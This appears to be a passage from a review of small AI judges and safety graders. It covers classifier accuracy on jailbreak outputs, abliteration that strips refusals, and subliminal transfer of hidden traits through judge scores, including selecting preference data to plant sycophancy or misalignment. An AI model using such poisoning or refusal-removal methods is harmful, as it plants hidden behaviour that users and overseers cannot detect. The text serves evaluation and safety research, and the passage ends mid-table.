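The test was easier than it looks because every request appeared in both the training and test data, with different answers. The kappa of 0.810 therefore measures how well the grader handles new answers to familiar requests. The comparison with existing safety classifiers is also uneven, because WildGuard (0.606) and the HarmBench classifier (0.525) had not been trained on SORRY-Bench's definition of fulfilment.

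Later evidence suggests that the grader also works on new requests. In 2026, Quan and colleagues used it to measure how often 32 models refused requests to design toxic proteins. In their check on 200 answers, it agreed with people 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, compared with 94.0% and 0.88 for GPT-4o. They estimated that its errors changed their final measure of risk by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the full test, it found no refusals in several models' 631 answers, so it rarely mistakes compliance for refusal.

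Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, also used the Mistral-7B grader to score modified versions of small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* replaced that grader with GPT-4o mini. Two papers that report SORRY-Bench results can therefore have measured slightly different things.

Other common small graders include WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard models, GuardReasoner-8B and the 13-billion-parameter HarmBench classifier. GuardReasoner-8B did best of seven refusal graders in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) and came close to human agreement. It matched people on 95.1% of 2,250 XSTest answers, while the human annotators matched one another on 97.9%.

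### An audit of disputed answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, reports much worse results for harm. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked some directly and used four kinds of attack for the others. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted answers rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful.

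The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison, they balanced the data so that half the answers for each model and type of test were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Smaller models' answers were slightly harder to grade on average.

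Accuracy also varied with the type of attack. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the team measured how well JailJudge's scores separated harmful answers from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.64 for an attack that doesn't use a grader and 0.48 for a related one that is refined with a grader's feedback. Changing the score at which JailJudge labels an answer harmful would not fix this, because the scores barely separate the two groups.

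People labelled only the answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, so these figures do not apply to ordinary answers. The researchers did this to save money, since most answers in such tests are plain refusals. But it removed nearly all the easy cases and kept the answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as harmful.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a first grader flags 90 of these and 90 harmless ones. A second grader that gives the same verdicts is right on 90 of the 180 flagged answers, or 50%, but on 900 of all 1,000 answers, or 90%. Near-chance accuracy in the audit may therefore mean that the four graders share many of StrongREJECT's errors, and does not mean that they guess on everything.

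The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because they fit the paper's statement that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose. People therefore rejected nearly four in five of the answers StrongREJECT flagged as harmful in this sample, which is more worrying than the printed percentages suggest.

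False alarms matter most when a test allows many attempts and counts one flagged answer as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One attack in the audit used up to 10,000 attempts per request. Against the smallest model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

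### Correcting a reported success rate

That correction uses the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful:

$$\text{corrected success rate} = \text{reported success rate} \times \text{precision}$$

If a grader flags 40% of answers as harmful and about three quarters of those flags are correct, the corrected rate is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. This correction removes false alarms but does not add the harmful answers that the grader missed. Accounting for those requires the grader's recall, which is the share of harmful answers that it flags.

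Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both of these for the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models on 596 human-labeled answers that no other grader had filtered. The reported and corrected success rates in the table are derived from Gao's figures. The true success rate, based on the human labels, was about 45%.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
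|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3% | 3% |

The success rate measured on the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful answers. It cannot help the Qwen models, which are usually right when they flag an answer but miss most of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy of 57.1% is barely better than the roughly 55% it would have scored by marking every answer harmless.

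The HarmBench classifier's 90.1% is also far above its 45% and 58% in the audit. Gao's figure may overstate its accuracy, because HarmBench's developers assembled those 596 answers to validate this classifier. Its accuracy on all the answers in a new test is probably between these results.

A precision figure from one test should not be reused in another, because precision falls when harmful answers are rarer. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of harmless answers. If only 5% of a safer model's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag 97.4% of those and 16% of the rest, or about 20% of all answers. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision of 83.5% gives an estimated harm rate of 17%, more than three times the true rate. Precision in the new test is only 24%, which gives the correct rate of about 5%.

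If the grader's recall and its false-positive rate f (the share of harmless answers it flags) stay the same from test to test, another formula corrects both kinds of error:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{\text{recall} - f}$$

For the safer model, this is (0.20 − 0.16)/(0.974 − 0.16), or about 5%. But the audit suggests that error rates change with the answering model and the type of test, so it is more reliable to have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from the test itself.

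### Chat models that misread refusals

The chat models in Gao's test may have missed some harm because Gao did not tune the prompt or because the models were compressed to 4 bits. But they also reacted strongly to surface wording, much like the judges that prefer apologies. Putting one refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts, compared with 0.4% for the HarmBench classifier. Changes in style can also mislead trained graders. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the answers were restyled but remained just as harmful.

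*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models were also unreliable at recognising refusals. The study graded answers from ten models and from a copy of each that had been abliterated, or modified to suppress refusals. Refusal counts from OpenAI's closed ChatGPT-5 had a correlation of 0.98 with human counts. GLM-4 reached about 0.79 and a simple phrase search about 0.75, while the smaller open graders did worse or gave inconsistent results. They often missed refusals that were indirect or included some help.

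The human check covered 200 answers, but these came from 20 systems answering the same ten prompts, which cannot include many kinds of request. The correlations compare total counts for each system, so a grader that missed one refusal and counted one non-refusal as a refusal would appear to have made no error.

Agnihotri and colleagues report that models tended to misclassify answers from their own family. SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and GLM-4 labelled nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled compliant. For abliterated models, several graders instead counted too few refusals.

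The evidence for a family effect is weak. A grader that labels nearly everything a refusal will misclassify other models' answers as well as its own family's. The reference labels also came from ChatGPT-5 instead of people. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model grade its own refusals without a human check.

### Seven safety judges in Chinese

A much larger test from September 2026 shows how much harm specialised graders can miss. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 answers from four large models to risky Chinese queries, most of which disguised the request. The table shows how seven safety judges did on the 35,508 answers to disguised queries. Qwen3Guard can also label a case as disputed, so it has two rows, one counting those cases as safe and the other counting them as unsafe.

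| Judge | Recall | Harmless answers flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% | 83.6% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% | 83.1% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
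| NeMo Guard (8B) | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% | 80.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 82.1% |

About 80% of the answers were safe, so a judge that called everything safe would have nearly matched most of these accuracies. PolyGuard did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of the safe answers than of the unsafe ones. When the layout of the text hid the content, even the best of the seven judges caught only 26% of the unsafe answers.

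Unlike *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this benchmark labels answers whether or not a grader flagged them, so it can measure missed harm as well as false alarms. Both errors are serious here, and correcting for precision alone can make an estimate of the harm rate less accurate. YuFeng-XGuard flags about 23% of the answers, close to the true harm rate of 20%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Multiplying by its precision lowers the estimate to 13%. WildGuard flags only about 7%, and the same correction lowers that to less than 5%.

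The Chinese benchmark's weakness is that most of its labels came from large language models. When three models agreed on a label, safety experts inspected a 20% sample of the answers, and the other labels were accepted. When the models disagreed, a fourth model reviewed the case and the experts inspected a larger share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has human labels for every answer in its audit, but the audit covers only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged.

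Some of the apparent errors also depend on the benchmark's policy. In one case, a user asked for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translated it accurately. The benchmark labels the answer unsafe because it repeats the message without a warning. MD-Judge also classified it as unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard classified it as safe. Many people would consider it safe too, since a translator's job is to convey what a text says.

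## How a judge's traits can pass to the model it trains

A judge that favours long answers or refusals can teach a student to write more of them, and the reason is visible in the chosen answers. But a trait can also pass between models through data that contains no mention of it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Two studies from 2026 test whether it happens when a judge only ranks or scores the student's own text.

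### Subliminal learning

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of these continuations. The numbers have nothing to do with cats, but the student may start to name the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example reply.

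The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. Earlier studies found it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. When Hu and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the students' preferences barely changed. Yet the Llama data did contain the teacher's preference. When the team searched for the system prompt that best explained the numbers, they reliably found prompts naming the right animal. The Llama students also picked up the preference when the team added 16 random tokens to their system prompt during training and testing. So even if a trait doesn't transfer in one training run, the data may still contain it.

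Traits can sometimes pass between unrelated models too. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment towards Catholicism, the UK or Stalin from one model family to another.

### A judge with a favourite animal

In these experiments, the teacher writes the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student writes the texts instead, and the biased model only chooses between them.

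The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge then scored each continuation c by how much likelier it became when the judge's system prompt described a love of the target animal:

$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{biased prompt}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The neutral prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The continuation with the highest Δs became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer.

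The team trained three versions of the student with DPO. The normal version used these labels, and the swapped version used the same pairs with the labels reversed. For the control, the judge had no favourite animal, so the team labelled the most likely continuation under the neutral prompt as chosen and the least likely as rejected. Each model then answered variations of a multiple-choice question about its favourite of five animals. The table shows how the probability of choosing the target animal differed from the control, apparently in percentage points. The last column comes from ordinary subliminal learning, in which a biased teacher writes the numbers.

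| Target animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Gap between them | Teacher writes the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | +4.64 |

The labels moved the student in the expected direction for all three animals, but only slightly for the panda. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's original preference for pandas may have been too weak. Fine-tuning the student to imitate the chosen lists, without DPO, produced gaps of only 1.2 to 2.3 points.

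The gap between normal and swapped labels is better evidence than either comparison with the control, because the control student learned to write typical number lists, which could change its answers about animals. The reported uncertainties cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so it is unclear how often repeating the training would give the same result.

According to the abstract, the effect grows over repeated rounds of training. It did grow with imitation, but with DPO the gap shrank in the second round for every animal. For the cat, it fell from 13.34 to 8.24.

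### Why the subtraction matters

Suppose list P has a log-likelihood of −40.0 under the neutral prompt and −39.6 under the cat prompt, while list Q has −30.0 and −30.1. Subtracting the neutral score from the cat score gives +0.4 for P and −0.1 for Q, so P becomes the chosen list. Without the subtraction, a judge with the cat prompt would choose Q by a wide margin. A judge with a lion prompt or no favourite animal would probably choose Q too, because Q is a much more typical list.

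The subtraction removes what these judges share and leaves only the animal's influence. In the experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the shared part made up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect, and ordinary judging doesn't remove it. Choosing the highest and lowest of five scores also gives the judge more influence than judging a fixed pair, because it can select any of 20 ordered pairs.

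Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary judge, which was shown two number lists in both orders and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". They averaged the probabilities of each verdict over the two orders. If the trait had passed to the student, the student's normal version should have given the target animal a higher probability than the swapped version did on most questions. It did so on 0% of the questions for the cat, 12% for the lion and 34% for the panda.

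The team interprets this as a failure to separate the two versions, but 0% is a clear separation in the wrong direction. The questions were all variations of one question put to the same two models, so a chance difference in training could have affected nearly all the answers. A judge that had already acquired the preference through fine-tuning did better when it also had the biased prompt, with 84% for the lion and 62% for the panda, but only 2% for the cat. These results do not show that ordinary pairwise verdicts can reliably pass on a hidden trait.

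### Training on the judge's full score

Kim and Choi dropped the subtraction and used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

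The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and each had a judge built from the same model as the student. The judge scored the student's text by the log-likelihood it assigned to that text, rather than by writing a grade. The judge got its favourite animal either from a system prompt or from fine-tuning on 400 examples. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. A filter gave the lowest score in the group to any list that broke the format or contained the animal's name.

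Training changes a student for many reasons besides the judge's favourite animal, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both started from the same weights and prompts, but one had, for example, a judge that loved sloths and the other a judge that loved lemurs. The researchers measured B, the student's log-probability of naming the sloth minus that of naming the lemur, averaged over 40 test items. Transfer after 80 training steps is half the difference between the two students' changes in B:

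$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big)$$

The experiment had 48 conditions, which combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two conditions because the student wrote too few valid lists. Each of the other 46 had 8 to 28 pairs of students. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 conditions at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that at most about 5% of such findings should be false alarms. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 effects were in the direction of the judge's preference, and six of them came from number lists, which contain no letters.

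The effects were small. The average S in these 18 conditions was 0.035, meaning that the ratio between the two names' probabilities was about 7% higher under one judge than under the other. The largest difference was about 18%. The researchers also sampled answers in 12 conditions. In two of them, the student's choice of animal moved in the judge's direction, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests.

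S can also be positive when the student's preference for the judge's animal weakens. In the first eight pairs of one Llama condition, both students moved away from sloths, but B fell less under the sloth judge (by 0.59) than under the lemur judge (by 0.77).

Kim and Choi also removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and transfer disappeared in both conditions they tested. This is a useful check on the method, but the result was almost guaranteed, because both students then received the same reward and could differ only by chance.

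### Four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. Emission means that the judge's animal affects its scores. When scoring invented words, judges favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring numbers, they had a slight bias towards larger or smaller values that depended on the animal in the system prompt but was unrelated to its real size.

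Absorption depends on the student as well. For each list c, let d(c) be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and let k(c) be how much likelier the list becomes when a small change to the student's weights raises B. The first training step then changes S by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where η is the learning rate. If the lists that the sloth judge favours are also the ones that become likelier as the student leans towards sloths, S rises. If d and k are unrelated, the judge's preference affects the scores but does not push the student towards either animal.

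In the transfer stage, these small pushes have to add up over 80 steps while the student's lists keep changing. The student's behaviour changes only if the shift reaches the words it would use. In one Llama condition, the two students differed on the test items in the direction of their judges' preferences, but not on the capitalised names "Sloth" and "Lemur", which would begin a direct answer.

Absorption before training correlated with transfer but did not predict well whether transfer would be established. A classifier based on it was right 57% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "not established".

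Much of the effect seems to come from the animal's name in the judge's prompt, so some of what passed to the students may not have been a preference. Judges told "You hate sloths" kept much of the number bias of judges told to love them. Kim and Choi retrained six conditions with different prompts, and established transfer in five when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, three when it said the judge hated it, and two when it said the judge had "read about" it.

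Another test supports this by showing that a judge can hold a preference without passing it on. The researchers fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one the judge preferred. These judges learned the preference and applied it to new comparisons, but their students showed no positive transfer in the three conditions tested.

### Judges built from other models

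When a Qwen model scored the Llama student and a Llama model scored the Qwen student, none of the 46 conditions met the criterion for detecting transfer. The average S was 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges built from the student's own model. The animal still affected the scores from the other family's judges, but it raised the scores of different lists than it did with judges built from the student's own model.

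Kim and Choi also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as judges in eight conditions where using the student's own model as the judge had produced transfer. They detected no transfer in any of the 16 combinations, even when judge and student belonged to the same family, so a shared family is evidently not equivalent to a shared base model. But each test had only eight pairs of students, so it could have missed a small effect.

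Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a base model. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from ordinary preference datasets using a score much like the one in the number-list study. The score measures how much a system prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. Using a prompt to respond in Spanish, they selected pairs from a dataset that contained no Spanish, and the student trained on those pairs responded in Spanish. Their explanation is that most pairs agree or disagree very slightly with any given behaviour, and thousands of slight agreements add up.

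Hu and colleagues repeated this with the small open model OLMo-2-1B, which selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to encourage either sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in OLMo-2-1B itself and in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The effect may have transferred between models because ordinary text offers many more ways to express a trait than number lists do. But the method again subtracts a neutral score and keeps only the most useful 3% of the data, so it is better evidence about deliberate data poisoning than about accidental transfer in ordinary judging.

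### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A favourite animal is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the test items asked about the students' own manner. The table gives the average transfer after 80 steps, divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of students. Bold marks the established results. A negative value means the student with the rude, harsh or persuasive judge ended up leaning less towards that trait, relative to its starting point, than the student with the opposite judge.

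| Judge's trait | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh | +0.07 | +0.10 | **+0.95** | **+0.62** |
| Persuasive | +0.10 | **+0.51** | **+0.42** | **−0.41** |

Four of the six established effects were in the same direction as the judge's traits, and two were in the opposite direction. The values measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. Based on the probabilities that the Qwen students gave to rude or harsh descriptions of themselves, their choices would change by at most one percentage point.

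Kim and Choi call this a safety risk, and it is worrying that a judge's manner can affect a student through lists of invented words. But the study measured how students described themselves, not whether they became ruder to users. The two reversals also show that a student does not always move towards its judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also be biased when it evaluates a finished student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour students trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. This differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers, because the student is a different model that has learned to write like the judge. Unlike subliminal learning, which changes the student, preference leakage distorts the student's evaluation.

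The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, and the same three large models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score for students i and j is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

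W_ii is student i's win rate when judged by the model that wrote its training data, and W̄_i is its average win rate across the two judges. If the students are otherwise evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means each judge prefers its own student about 62% of the time. The table averages results on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| The two data sources and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
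|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so a bias that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B share would cancel out. Their near-zero scores in the last row therefore do not prove that they are unbiased.

Further tests used the Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other recent models from the same families as the data sources, and to 2.8% when they were older generations. Students trained first on human-written answers and then with DPO on the judges' preference labels had a score of 5.2%. This training method is the closest match to RLAIF, and the result suggests that labels pass on much less of a judge's style than full answers do.

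The smallest students in each family tested (1 to 3 billion parameters) showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn repeated surface features such as formatting. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so hiding the students' names would not solve the problem.

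All these judges were closed or much larger than 14 billion parameters. Leakage may be stronger or weaker with a small judge, but it is safest to evaluate a student with a judge from a different family than the model that supplied the student's training data or labels.

### When judge and student share a base model

Many researchers use the same model as both the judge and the model being trained, as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did with Llama-3-8B. Kim and Choi detected transfer in this arrangement, so a judge from another family is preferable if it is equally accurate. The evidence does not justify choosing a much less accurate one. The hidden effects were tiny compared with visible biases, such as the preference for brevity that shortened the essays in Qian's experiment. Longer training did not necessarily strengthen the hidden effects either. In one 160-step condition, S peaked at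 0.100 near step 48 and then fell to 0.018.

Written verdicts probably pass on less of a judge's trait than log-likelihoods do. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference in two conditions, so the order of the answers was enough to pass on the trait. But a judge that writes grades from 1 to 10 will give many answers the same grade, which removes much of that order.

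Reading the training data is unlikely to reveal a hidden trait. A researcher can instead train pairs of student models that differ only in their judge, and compare them on traits that the labels should not affect. This takes several pairs, because chance differences between training runs are often larger than the effect.

Another way to check preference data for a hidden trait is to search for the system prompt that best explains the preference pairs, as Hu and colleagues did. For almost every student model, at least one of three searches on the selected data found a prompt that revealed the hidden sycophancy or misalignment, while searches on randomly chosen pairs almost always found generic prompts. The method worked even with a 1-billion-parameter model, but the team tried it only on data built to contain a trait.

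Neither study of judges tested whether a tendency to refuse can pass to a student in this way. Most of the judges were safety-tuned chat models, but each student in the main experiments was a copy of the same model and already had the same safety tuning. Lyu and Rahmani did measure refusals after training on a safety-tuned judge's labels, but the answers in their data included refusals, so the student could learn from those directly. A proper test would have a chat model and its abliterated copy score the same kind of number lists from identical students, and compare how often the two groups of students refuse.

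## Making small judges more reliable by fine-tuning, juries and escalation

Judging each pair in both orders corrects much of a small judge's position bias, but not its other biases or mistakes. To reduce those, researchers retrain the judge, tune its prompt, correct its scores with human labels, or read its internal activations. They also let several judges vote or pass doubtful cases to a stronger model.

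### Fine-tuning

Open judges could not both score single answers and compare pairs before *Prometheus 2*. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a model for each task and merged the two sets of weights. The merged judge agreed with people and with closed judges more closely than any other open judge they tested. Ordinary chat models soon overtook it. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) lists average scores over three kinds of judging task of 0.520 for Prometheus-2-7B and 0.660 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

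The company Atla trained its own judge, Selene Mini, by fine-tuning that Llama model on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. Each example came with a correct judgment, such as "A is better" or a score of 2 out of 5. Atla added a wrong judgment to each, at least two points off if it was a score, and had a language model write a critique arguing for each judgment. It then used DPO to train the model to favour the correct judgment and its critique over the wrong ones, with an added loss term that directly raised the likelihood of the correct ones. The generated critique contradicted the judgment it was supposed to defend in 0.8% of the correct examples, which Atla filtered out, and in 23.7% of the wrong ones.

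In Atla's own tests, fine-tuning a Llama model to produce Selene raised the average score from 0.660 to 0.756, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.743. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.1% on RewardBench and from 65.0% to 86.3% on a benchmark of common judging biases, but fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on long answers to questions. The improvement on biases did not show up in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark designed by other researchers, where Selene lost about as much accuracy as the original Llama model.

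A much smaller judge can do well on a narrow task. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, compressed to 4 bits, to grade answers to 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service's website. Seven small models answered each question, and annotators gave every answer two sets of scores, from −2 to 2, on six criteria such as clarity and accuracy. Wang and Lee measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

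$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, but it also works with more than two raters. When scores are ordered, it can count a large difference between them as worse than a small one.

The fine-tuned judge reached an alpha of 0.577, and the best closed model, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.246. The lead is 0.33, although the paper's abstract gives 0.23. Either figure may be too high, because the test set may contain altered copies of training examples. Wang and Lee enlarged the dataset by rewording the instructions, reordering the parts of the prompt and masking random tokens, and only then split it into training and test sets. Without the added examples, the best alpha was 0.438, still well ahead of GPT-5-mini.

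Wang and Lee repeated the method on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion. After training on GoEmotions labels, their small model reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the best closed model. This suggests that the training method works on other tasks, but it doesn't show that a judge trained on prison-service answers can grade anything else, so a researcher with a new rubric would need new human scores. In both experiments, the small model had learned how the annotators applied their categories from hundreds or thousands of human labels, while the closed models had only a prompt.

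Judges trained for general use can fail on unfamiliar data too. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tested two of them on users' votes between chatbots. JudgeLM-7B agreed with 42% of the votes and PandaLM-7B with 38%, while always picking the longer answer matched 42%.

### Searching for better settings

Salinas and colleagues searched for the best way to use small judges without changing the models' weights. They combined seven open models with 80 prompts, four temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and the choice of judging each pair of answers in one order or both, for a total of 4,480 configurations.

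The team tried every configuration on 400 human-labelled comparisons, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on the full set of 3,548. At each stage they ranked configurations by both accuracy and cost. The search took 4.65 million judgments and about $2,100 of computing. Testing every configuration on the full set would have taken about 15.9 million judgments.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did best when they scored each of the two answers from 0 to 10. Using a low temperature and averaging the scores over both orders of the answers also helped. Asking the models to explain before scoring lowered agreement, and including a worked example in the prompt confused the smaller models. None of the seven models had been trained to reason at length, so the finding about explanations may not apply to newer ones.

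The table shows agreement with people on 3,000 new comparisons. People could call a tie, so random guessing scores 33%.

| Judge | Agreement | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 42% | – |
| JudgeLM-7B | 42% | $8.60 |
| Best configuration under 10 billion parameters | 45% | $0.21 |
| Best configuration with a model of about 70 billion | 49% | $0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini with the Arena-Hard prompt | 50% | $1.20 |

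The best small judge was cheap, but it beat always picking the longer answer by only 3 points. Qwen2.5-7B with a default prompt also agreed with people 45% of the time on a different sample of the same votes, so the search may have added little for small models. Results were better on PandaLM's own test set, where the small judge matched GPT-4 at 67%.

The search selected judge configurations for agreement with people and low cost, but did not select for low bias. Position bias probably did not get worse, because configurations that agreed more with people reversed fewer verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped (a correlation of −0.79). Salinas and colleagues did not check for bias toward length or style, and a preference for longer answers can raise agreement if people also tend to prefer them.

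### Correcting scores with human preferences

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, use a small set of human preferences to correct a judge that ranks models. The judge, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 that runs on a laptop, scores two models' answers from 1 to 10. Each model i also has a weight pᵢ, and it beats model j if

$$p_i\,S_{ij} > p_j\,S_{ji}$$

where S_ij is the score for model i's answer in the comparison with model j. The weights add up to 1 and must respect the human preferences. If people prefer model i to model j 75% of the time, for instance, pᵢ must be at least three times pⱼ. Among all the weights that meet these conditions, the method picks the most even set, the one with the highest entropy.

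The weights can reverse the judge's verdict. With a ratio of three, model i wins even if the judge gives its answer 3 points and the other answer 8, because 3 × 3 is more than 8. Much of the final ranking may therefore come directly from the human preferences.

Daynauth and colleagues collected 360 human comparisons for each of two writing tasks in a to-do-list app. The corrected rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with human rankings on one task and 0.57 on the other. The correlations for G-Eval, a method based on GPT-4, were 0.41 and −0.55. But the study ranked only about eleven models, too few for a correlation of 0.57 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Daynauth and colleagues do not report how many of the comparisons they used to set the weights and how many they used to test them, and they give no results for the same judge without weights.

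SLMEval also cannot improve most preference labels for training, because both answers in a pair usually come from the same student. They then have the same weight, which cancels out.

### Reading the judge's activations

A judge's verdict can be wrong even when its activations contain the information needed for a better one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on the activations of 50 open-weight judges. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the probes matched human labels 84.6% of the time, while the judges' verdicts matched them only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers.

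Answer length explains part of that gain. The better answer in this benchmark is usually shorter, and always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes were still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain information about quality that is not reflected in the verdict, but the headline figure overstates how much.

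On more ordinary data, the probes add almost nothing. The table compares them with the averaged verdicts and shows how well a classifier that uses only length predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe |
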